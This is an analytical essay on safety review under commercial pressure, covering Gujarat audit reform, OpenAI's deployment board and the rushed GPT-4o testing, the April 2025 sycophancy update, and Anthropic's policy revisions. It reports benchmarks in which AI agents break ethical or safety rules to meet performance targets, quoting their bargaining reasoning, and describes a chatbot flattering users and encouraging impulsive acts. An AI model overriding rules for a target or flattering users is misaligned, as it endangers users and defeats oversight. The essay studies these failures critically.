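About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the others. The fall came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The way the regulator punished violations probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where a plant's reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where the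 reading was above the limit but less than one and a half times it. An honest report was therefore much riskier for a very dirty plant than for one slightly over the limit.

The size of the improvement depends partly on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system. The researchers thought these readings were genuine, but when they capped them, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They also tentatively estimated the reform's benefits at about $7,300 per plant and its costs at about $1,300.

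The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But every auditor in the new system became eligible for it at the same time, so there was no randomised comparison. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the auditors might have learned to collude with the people who checked them.

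Many of the Gujarat auditors almost certainly knew that their reports were false, because people who invent a reading know that they have not taken one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about deliberate falsification than about rationalisation. It still bears on the claim by Bazerman and others that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The same firms reported much more honestly once the plant no longer chose or paid them and someone might repeat their work. In the laboratory, changing only the fee had no clear effect, but every agent there still had a client to serve.

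### AI agents with a target and a rule

Researchers have run similar tests on AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) sets up scenarios in which an agent can meet a performance target by breaking an ethical, legal or safety rule. Each scenario has one version in which the instructions directly require the result and another in which they only tie the agent's performance to a target. The second version is closer to production pressure because nobody tells the agent to break a rule.

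Across twelve models, the rate of violations ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most models broke the rules in at least a quarter of cases. Newer models may have different rates. The range matters more than any single rate because it shows that this kind of pressure affects some models more than others.

When the researchers later had models assess their own conduct, the models often judged it unethical. This is weaker evidence of a knowing override than it seems, because a model may recognise a violation when asked about it even if it did not consider the question during the task. Ethical fading would produce the same pattern in people.

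Two related papers examine the reasoning that agents write down as they work. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) compares agents under low and high pressure in tasks such as planning a trip within a budget or assisting with patients when time is short. It scores this reasoning on a scale from zero, for a justified refusal, through "ambivalent bargaining" to an explicit decision to override the rule. In one low-pressure example, the agent noticed that it could not reach its goal within the rules and refused to continue. *Agentic Pressure* (2026), which shares the scale and much of the text, illustrates bargaining with the line "It is forbidden, but maybe I can check if an exception applies".

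That line resembles the search for a permissible reason that Kunda described in people. But a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its action, and a model trained on human writing may just reproduce the excuses people make. These tests are useful for predicting what AI agents will do under pressure, but much less useful for understanding the engineers and executives who approve AI systems.

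### From volunteers to review boards

Nobody in these experiments sat on a real safety review board, so applying the results to one takes some guesswork. Expertise alone probably wouldn't protect a board from these errors, since experienced auditors showed as much bias as junior ones, and NASA staff made the same mistake about near misses as students did.

The stakes on a real board are much higher, which could make reviewers either stricter or more lenient. A reviewer who approves a dangerous product may face a lawsuit or the end of a career, but also feels pressure to approve from colleagues who have worked for months towards the launch. Moore and colleagues argue that the pressure to approve usually has more influence, because it is immediate and certain, while punishment is distant and unlikely. This is plausible, but they did not test it against a realistic threat of punishment.

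A board also decides as a group, whereas these experiments measured the judgements of individuals. Discussion could improve a decision if one member has no stake in the launch and feels free to object. It could also make the decision worse, since four people who share a bias may take their agreement as confirmation. The teleconference before Challenger included vigorous argument and still ended in a bad decision, so discussion alone doesn't guarantee a good one.

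Professional auditors showed a modest bias in cases chosen because the rules gave no clear answer. A similar bias on a review board would therefore matter most where the evidence was thin. If it were the same size, the board would approve about eight more products in every 100 borderline cases than it would without the conflict of interest. Nobody could tell which eight approvals were due to the bias, because every approval would be supported by a reasonable argument.

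The Gujarat reform is easier to apply to a company's safety tests than to its judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. An outsider can repeat a random fifth of the tests, much as the engineering colleges repeated readings of smoke and waste water. But the colleges could compare an instrument's reading with a legal limit, and no instrument measures whether a risk is acceptable, so a second reviewer can only offer another opinion. That opinion would be most useful if the company had neither chosen nor paid the reviewer, and if the reviewer gave it before learning what the company had decided.

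## OpenAI's release board, 2022–2023

Before OpenAI set up its Safety Advisory Group, it shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in the company. The board was meant to check powerful new models for serious risks before public release. Former OpenAI staff and directors say that Microsoft bypassed the board once, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, twice made false statements about what had been approved or needed approval. In the disasters described earlier, people approved a system on weak evidence, whereas the main question here is whether anyone reviewed the products at all.

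Some of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival company, accused Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. The court therefore did not rule on OpenAI's safety practices. Musk said he would appeal.

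### How the board worked

Microsoft described the board in a paper for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. Staff prepared documents showing how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including by trying to make the model misbehave. Microsoft then separately reviewed the model as part of a finished product.

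In describing these procedures, Microsoft does not name the board's members, say how many came from each company or explain how they settled disagreements. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the people who judged a model's safety were also responsible for its launch.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division until April 2024, said the company's safety procedures, including this board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. That could mean the board was weak, or that teams fixed problems before the board's review.

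### Microsoft's test in India

Kokotajlo made the first detailed public allegation about the board in a *New York Times* report of June 2024, reprinted by the NZ Herald. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, but did nothing to stop a wider release.

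None of this was first-hand. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied it, saying that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article, and that it rested on what "some employees believed".

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation published by *The New Yorker* in April 2026, which drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents. According to the article, OpenAI had advised against the GPT-4 test in India, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Microsoft eventually withdrew its denial and confirmed the test. This admission is stronger evidence than any of the former OpenAI employees' statements, because Microsoft ran the test and had a strong reason to deny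 it.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, gave a similar account under oath. She testified that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it, and offered this as an example of how OpenAI had shifted its focus from research to products (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches*, 2026).

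Microsoft's Shaw said in 2024 that a "predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first product based on GPT-4, which came out in early 2023. But according to Microsoft's 2023 paper, the board's procedures dated from 2021 and the companies had applied them to GPT-4. Shaw may have been referring to the same body under an earlier name.

It is also unclear which model behaved strangely. According to Semafor, Microsoft said in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models in India" since late 2020. Some of the complaints from Indian users may therefore not have been about GPT-4.

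### Three features and one approval

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another of the OpenAI directors' grievances was that Altman did not tell them Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. The directors had first-hand knowledge of what he had told them, but not of the test itself.

The same account says that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later learned that it had approved only one. Her discovery shows that Altman's statement was wrong, but not that he knew it was. The safety board might have rejected the other two or not finished reviewing them. Dated records of its decisions, and of what Altman had received, would help to settle whether he knew.

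In a podcast interview quoted by Fortune (2024), Toner accused Altman of dishonesty in general terms, saying that for years he had withheld information from the directors, misrepresented events at the company and in some cases lied outright. She was not under oath, but she and another former director, Tasha McCauley, later gave evidence at the trial. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports testimony from former directors that they had dismissed Altman in November 2023 over his honesty, candour and "resistance to board oversight". He returned five days later, after employees protested.

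Altman disputed this on the witness stand. "I was not trying to deceive the Board," he said, adding that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings". If he misunderstood what the safety board had approved, the case is closer to structural secrecy than to concealment. If he knew that two approvals were missing, it is more like BAE's failure to disclose the Nimrod's open hazards. Either way, the directors would have wrongly believed that a review had taken place or that it had ended in approval.

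### The disputed legal exemption

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, gave the most direct evidence about the safety board. In recorded testimony played to the jury on 6 May 2026, she said Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the board's review. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth.

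Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quotes her saying that "what Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing". She sent the model to the board anyway.

Murati knows first-hand what Altman and Kwon each told her, but not what Kwon had told Altman. Altman might have misunderstood Kwon's advice, or presented a narrower opinion as a full exemption. Her testimony is therefore strong evidence that the two accounts conflicted, but weaker evidence that Altman knew his was false.

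Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, made the same accusation in 2023, in a 52-page memo for the three independent directors that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". In a sworn deposition on 1 October 2025, he said that all the screenshots in the part of the memo about the false exemption had come from Murati and that he had never asked Kwon about it, so his memo is not independent evidence for the accusation.

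The model in the memo was GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the same one Murati described. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether it had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had opposed a review. At the time he thought he knew Altman's position, but he later realised that his knowledge was second-hand, and he called such knowledge "an invitation for further investigation". His memo and testimony therefore add little to Murati's account, though the screenshots could be valuable if they contain Altman's or Kwon's own words.

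Altman's reported replies at the trial were mostly general. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. OpenAI's defence also called Jeremy Kolter, an AI safety researcher on the company's board. He testified that, in his experience, OpenAI had not put profit ahead of safety, and that it had about 200 people working on safety. But Kolter became a director in August 2024, so he could not say from experience how Altman had treated the safety board a year earlier.

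Both main witnesses had something at stake. Altman was a defendant, and Murati now runs a competing AI company. Both testified under oath more than two years after the events, so messages from 2023 would be better evidence than their memories.

If Murati is right, the exemption would have removed the need for a safety sign-off. Similarly, regulators looked less closely at MCAS when Boeing described it as part of an existing system. The later dispute over GPT-4o, released in 2024, was about how thoroughly OpenAI had tested the model, not whether it needed testing.

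The reason anyone would have wanted GPT-4 Turbo to skip the review is less clear. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reports that an article in *The Atlantic*, based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, said Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". This suggests production pressure, but "seemingly" marks it as an inference about his motives. Altman may have thought the model was safe and the review a formality, in which case he could have knowingly bypassed the board without believing he was taking a risk.

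When Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, he told his team he was worried that "we are rushing forward regardless and rationalising our actions". His view carries some weight because he worked there, but he was judging the whole company, so his remark is not evidence about a particular release.

### Does it matter if a low-risk product skips review?

Campbell testified that the model tested in India posed little risk in itself. She was more concerned about the precedent, because OpenAI would need reliable safety procedures as its models became more powerful.

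A board that reviews every small test has less attention left for dangerous models. The Deployment Safety Board's rules allowed for this by requiring reviews only for models above a capability threshold. A company can exempt low-risk products without weakening its procedures if it writes the exemption in advance and someone outside the product team confirms that it applies. In India, however, Microsoft went ahead without clearance.

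The model is also easier to call low-risk in hindsight. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says that, without safety measures, GPT-4 could give more detailed guidance than earlier models on harmful or illegal activities. A limited search test may have exposed users to very little of this, but the review was partly meant to find out whether that was so before the test began.

Even a small effect on later decisions could matter more than the original risk. Suppose reviewing a search test prevents one unit of expected harm, while reviewing the next, more powerful model prevents 100. Skipping the first review adds one unit of expected harm. If it also makes the company two percentage points more likely to skip the second, that adds another two. These numbers are invented, but they show how Campbell could be right about both the low risk and the importance of the precedent.

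There is only weak evidence that the India test had such an effect. Microsoft says that its first GPT-4 product went through a review before its release in early 2023, and Murati says she sent the later model to the board. If both are right, skipping the board did not become routine. But Murati also says that Altman tried to exempt a model within about a year of the India test, and Kokotajlo says that the board let Microsoft's breach pass. This resembles the early stages of the normalisation of deviance. However, Altman might have claimed the exemption without the India test, and a handful of decisions is too few to show whether one led to another.

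The test may have done more immediate harm. In February 2023, soon after Microsoft released its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users, the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. Users in India had apparently seen similar behaviour months earlier, according to Fortune (2023). International Business Times UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* reports that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against launching the chatbot before it was ready.

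If Microsoft had asked the board for approval in 2022, the board could have required it to report odd or hostile replies before the chatbot reached more people. By Kokotajlo's account, the board learned of the problems only after users had encountered them. An early review might not have caught them all, especially if some came from the older models that Microsoft was also testing in India. But the test was a low-risk chance to find faults before a larger launch, and by skipping the review Microsoft made it less likely that anyone responsible for safety would hear about them in time.

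## GPT-4o: a one-week test and an update that testers doubted

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 as the new model behind ChatGPT, after about a week of tests for catastrophic risks. In April 2025 it approved an update that made the model flatter its users, although some of its testers had said that something felt off. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI reviewed GPT-4o both times, so the main questions are what problems the reviews could have found and whether a bad result would have changed the company's plans.

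### One week in May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the safety framework it had adopted in December 2023. The framework's tests look for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, for example with a biological weapon. In a July 2024 *Washington Post* report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, three people familiar with the matter said that members of the safety team had felt pressured to hurry to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The testers fitted the tests into a single week, despite complaints from staff.

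OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. The invitations suggest that the company regarded the date as settled, but they do not prove that it would have launched whatever the tests found, because a party is easy to cancel. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three, who all spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation.

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful. She also said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. A representative of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said a week had been enough to complete the tests but the timing had been "squeezed". His team had rehearsed in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars,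 so that they could start as soon as the model was ready. He said the team agreed afterwards not to do it that way again.

Both sides therefore agree that the tests took a week and that the schedule was tight, but they disagree about whether a week was enough. The representative's answer covers the time needed to run the tests, but people also need time to interpret the results. His team had warned the Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders on releases, that it would have little time for this analysis. A week might be plenty for a model that passes every test, but far too short if staff have to design new tests to explain a puzzling result.

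The *Post* also quoted two former employees, but their remarks are better evidence of general production pressure at OpenAI than of what happened during the week of GPT-4o tests. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote of the company as a whole that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date, but he had resigned in February, so he cannot have been describing the GPT-4o tests from experience.

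### What a test is worth when everyone expects a pass

According to the *Post*, staff expected GPT-4o to pass. That isn't a problem in itself, since engineers mostly test things they expect to work. But a safety test reduces risk only if a bad result would change what the company does.

A company's willingness to cancel a launch when a model fails a safety test can matter more than the length of the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that a full test would catch 90% of dangerous models while a rushed one would catch 60%. If the company cancels the launch whenever a model fails, the chance of releasing a dangerous model falls to 0.5% with the full test and 2% with the rushed one. If the company would launch anyway, the chance stays at 5% with either test.

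By the representative's account, a failed test would have changed which version OpenAI launched. In April he had agreed a "fallback plan" with company leaders, including Mira Murati, to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested if the new tests turned up anything alarming. This was a sensible precaution, because it made a failed test much less disruptive. Thiokol's engineers had no safer booster to offer on the night before the Challenger launch, so they could only ask for a delay.

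OpenAI's leaders also agreed to the plan before they saw the results, which would have made a bad result harder to explain away. But "anything alarming" is too vague to be a threshold, so someone would still have had to decide, days before the launch, whether a result was alarming enough. As the representative described it, the plan allowed OpenAI to launch a different model but not to delay the launch.

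The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* offers two explanations for the rush. Either OpenAI accepted risks to society for commercial gain, or its managers thought people were exaggerating the dangers of current AI. In the second case, the managers would have seen the tests as close to a formality and little harm in hurrying them. They may have been right about GPT-4o. However, the same belief could persist as models become more capable, much as the assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" outlasted changes to the aircraft. A company that relies on this belief will put less effort into the tests that could show it to be wrong.

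### From months to days

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's test periods had become much shorter. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, says that eight people familiar with the matter described the tests as less thorough and said testers had recently had only days to assess OpenAI's models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. A tester quoted by Windows Central said that OpenAI wanted to release its models faster because demand had grown, and called this "a recipe for disaster".

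Cutting testing from six months to one week shortens it by about 96%, but duration is a crude measure of a test's quality. Automated tests can do overnight what once took people weeks, so a company could shorten the schedule without finding fewer faults. Automation works best for dangers that someone has already learned to measure. Nobody can automate a search for a problem they have not yet thought of, so specialists need time to use the model and notice what is odd about it.

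When the publication Obsolete asked OpenAI about the *Financial Times* story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated safety framework. The reply was weak because a published policy cannot show how long testers had with a particular model. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so "siloed", even inside the company, that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised or whether it had kept its promises. The account is a good example of structural secrecy, although it comes from one unnamed person.

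Some reviews have been longer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a review of the company's methods for testing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Outside experts spent several weeks on it, and OpenAI changed some of its tests in response. The company says it offers to pay all its outside assessors and that payment never depends on their findings. But it sets no minimum time for a test, and assessors need its approval before they publish. OpenAI also still chooses its assessors and pays those who accept payment, whereas auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly after the plants they audited stopped choosing and paying them.

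### How the April 2025 update passed its checks

Two weeks after the *Financial Times* report, OpenAI released the update that flattered users. The company reviewed its decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025). Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear, which here included validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive acts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a second account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

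The problem began in training. OpenAI has a model write answers to a question, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score draws on several sources, and for this update OpenAI added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can press after an answer. It also made other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory. Each change looked like an improvement by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the influence of the score's main source, which had been limiting sycophancy.

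Engineers produced many versions of the update and compared them. The one they chose, called HH internally, went through four kinds of check. The table combines the two accounts.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring versions |
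| Trial on a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in use | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it in its launch process. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but that work had not yet reached the people who approved launches. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its rival Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one too.

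The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. Both could be true if the discussion was not included in the formal test results. In that case, the people who approved the update may have received a vaguer warning than the testers could have given. Dated messages from the channel would help settle this.

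OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well. The review describes the decision as "the wrong call".

### Why OpenAI trusted the numbers

Neither account mentions a promised date for the update, which OpenAI expected to be fairly subtle. The pressure seems to have come from a measure of commercial success, the share of people who came back each day or week. By then, this measure had become important to the team led by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update. A company spokeswoman said that OpenAI tracks it because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to return to. That is reasonable, but the figure would also count people who return because the chatbot flatters them.

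The favourable figures had an advantage in the launch decision because people could compare them across versions. They could not do the same with the testers' impression that the model "felt off", and OpenAI had set no level of concern that would stop a launch. People could therefore set the testers' doubts aside without citing a number, but had to justify giving up a measured gain. Boisjoly faced a similar problem before the Challenger launch, when NASA asked him to quantify his concern about the seals in cold weather and he could not.

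The user trial was also a poor check on the testers' worry. OpenAI had relied partly on users' preferences both to train the model and to judge it. If people rate flattery more highly, OpenAI would have rewarded it at both steps. A larger trial would only have measured the same preference more precisely.

Choosing the most popular of several versions makes this worse. If ratings depended equally on usefulness and flattery, and the two varied independently and by the same amount between versions, half of the winner's lead over a typical version would, on average, come from flattery. The real proportion is unknown, but a company that picks the most popular version without measuring flattery will tend to pick a more flattering one.

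Rare harms are also hard to see in averages. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though this does not mean that ChatGPT caused them. In a trial of 10,000 people, that would be seven users. An update that doubled the rate would add only seven more, and those users might rate the chatbot highly.

By OpenAI's account, the people who approved the update knew about the doubts but thought the evidence in its favour was stronger, so this was not a knowing override. They may simply have misjudged the evidence. It would look more like rationalisation if they usually took such doubts seriously and dismissed them only when the usage figures were good, but OpenAI has published too little about its other updates for an outsider to check.

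### The withdrawal and the new rules

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce its flattery. It began restoring an earlier version on Monday, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said in its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison thought this statement "relatively thin" but was delighted with OpenAI's fuller review, which he compared to a good report on a technical outage (Willison, 2025). The review is unusually candid and gives outsiders most of the information they need to criticise the decision.

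Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic, although OpenAI described it as "more balanced". They also report that Sam Altman had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. Within days of its mistake, it had again accepted some flattery to keep improvements it could measure.

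The review announced several changes to how OpenAI approves updates. The most important was that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. OpenAI also promised to:

- test for sycophancy before each launch
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes try a model on volunteers first
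- announce small updates along with their known limitations.

Under the new rule, testers' doubts can in principle be enough to stop a launch, even without numerical evidence. But the review does not say who can stop a launch on these grounds, or how strong the doubts must be.

Commercial pressure continued after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025. Many users objected, and Platformer reported that the company restored access to its older models within about a week. In October, according to four employees, Turley told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI later announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that some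 users were again protesting.

### What the lawsuits allege about the 2024 schedule

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman that August. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that Altman brought forward the launch of GPT-4o to 13 May 2024, one day before a Google event, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week to meet the new date. They also allege that Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to try to make the model misbehave. The complaint says the new date "made proper safety testing impossible" (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025).

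The *Washington Post* report supports only part of this. It describes the one-week test and the pressure to meet a launch date, but does not say that OpenAI had planned months of testing or that Altman overruled anyone. Two June 2026 complaints from Tech Justice Law, *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* and *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*, repeat the charges in similar words and quote the same anonymous employee, so the repetition adds little evidence. Internal messages about the launch date could add much more if the courts make OpenAI produce them.

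Even if the allegations about the schedule are true, the schedule may not explain the deaths. The tests the *Post* described were for catastrophic risks, and more time testing for biological weapons risks would probably not have shown how GPT-4o would respond to a suicidal teenager over several months. The April 2025 update cannot have contributed to Adam's death, because OpenAI released it about two weeks after he died. The sycophantic March version, however, came out before his death.

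The Raines' stronger argument is that OpenAI relied almost entirely on single questions when it approved GPT-4o. They infer this from the system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, which they say gives GPT-4o a perfect score for handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5% in longer conversations. If they are right, a longer test period would have helped only if testers had used it to try longer conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on.

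A California court agreed in February 2026 to coordinate twelve cases against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the eight cases in the original request were over deaths. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings. If the court agrees, the product liability claims could fail, because product liability law covers products, not services.

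On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general also filed separate suits against OpenAI, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Two days later Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The families were still pursuing their claims there when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December 2026.

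## Safety rules rewritten or reread near a launch, 2025–2026

A company that writes its own safety framework can change it to allow the release of a model that an earlier version would have blocked, and still truthfully say that it followed the rules. It can also keep the text and accept weaker evidence that a model complies. Critics have accused Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of both.

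Changing a safety rule is often right. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks in 2023, before anyone had built the models that the strictest rules were meant for, so some rules were bound to need correcting. Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether revisions reflect learning or the normalisation of deviance. Over many revisions, learning should follow new safety information, while normalisation should follow competitive events. They call this a "partial discriminator" and leave others to test it on real revisions.

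Most of the evidence below comes from the companies' own documents. They are a reliable record of the rules' wording on a given date, but a much less reliable guide to why the companies changed the rules.

### Anthropic's security standard, eight days before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, matched dangerous capabilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Level (ASL) standards. The third level, ASL-3, has a deployment standard, meant to prevent misuse of a model, and a security standard, meant to prevent theft of its weights (the numbers that training produces). Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

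In version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic promised that its security standard would reduce "most insider risk", meaning threats from its own staff, and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) replaced this with a promise to reduce "basic insider risk".

| Possible thief | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
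|---|---|---|
| Employee with no access to systems that process weights | Covered | Covered |
| Employee who has such access or can request it | Covered in most cases | Not covered |
| Employee compromised by a foreign state | Covered unless highly sophisticated | Not covered |

In the new version, "sophisticated" refers to an employee's access. A researcher who works with the weights every day counts as a sophisticated insider even if he knows nothing about espionage.

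Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May, eight days after making that standard easier to meet. Applying ASL-3 was still a cautious choice. Anthropic said in its announcement that it had "proactively decided" to do so, and that its policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It thought a weapons disaster would be most likely if many people could use an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, which defeats a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely than theft to give them that access. Few employees could steal the model's weights, so it thought they added little to the risk. For models that automate AI research, its main worry was that a model might sabotage the company from within, which does not require theft. Anthropic's public version history calls the revision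 "minor".

Critics doubted that the exclusion was minor. Anthropic did not say how many employees have or can request access to systems that process weights, or exactly which systems it meant. If most of its researchers qualify, the exclusion is large. It may also weaken protections that the policy still promises. The standard covers criminal gangs and corporate spies, who often break in by taking over an employee's account. If a company cannot stop a researcher, it is hard to see how it could stop a gang using that researcher's account.

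The argument about automated research is also weaker than the one about weapons. ASL-3 security has to be enough until a model reaches the next threshold. By then, the model might be speeding up AI research considerably, which would give rivals and governments much more reason to steal it.

The timing also raised the suspicion that Anthropic revised the standard because it had not met it. Under the policy, once Anthropic could not rule out that a model needed ASL-3, it had to apply the standard, use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, or, if neither was possible, delete the weights. If Anthropic's security fell short of the old standard in mid-May, the revision spared it from having to use temporary measures or delete the weights. But Anthropic may equally have met the old standard and found it too expensive to maintain. In the changelog, Anthropic argues that the old standard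 was unnecessary but does not say whether it had met it.

Anthropic's change shows most of the signs of a sound revision described in the pump example, and only its date counts clearly against it. The company published an argument for the change and applied the change to all its models. Its rules also required the board to approve the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that advises on the policy.

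Seven weeks before the launch, in version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic had also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. The policy named capabilities that would probably require ASL-4 but left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards for a later update.

When Opus 4 came out, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* suggested that Anthropic might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Anthropic's version history mentioned the commitment that replaced the promise but not the promise itself. Obsolete later added that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, did discuss the change. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but only readers who opened that copy would have seen it.

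### How a staff survey settled a threshold for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's first policy relied on tests chosen in advance. In October 2024 the company dropped this requirement and instead asked staff to argue that a model was far enough below each threshold. It said fixed tests could miss new dangers or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are reasonable points, but the change also removed a safeguard against rationalisation, because staff can adjust an argument after they have seen the evidence.

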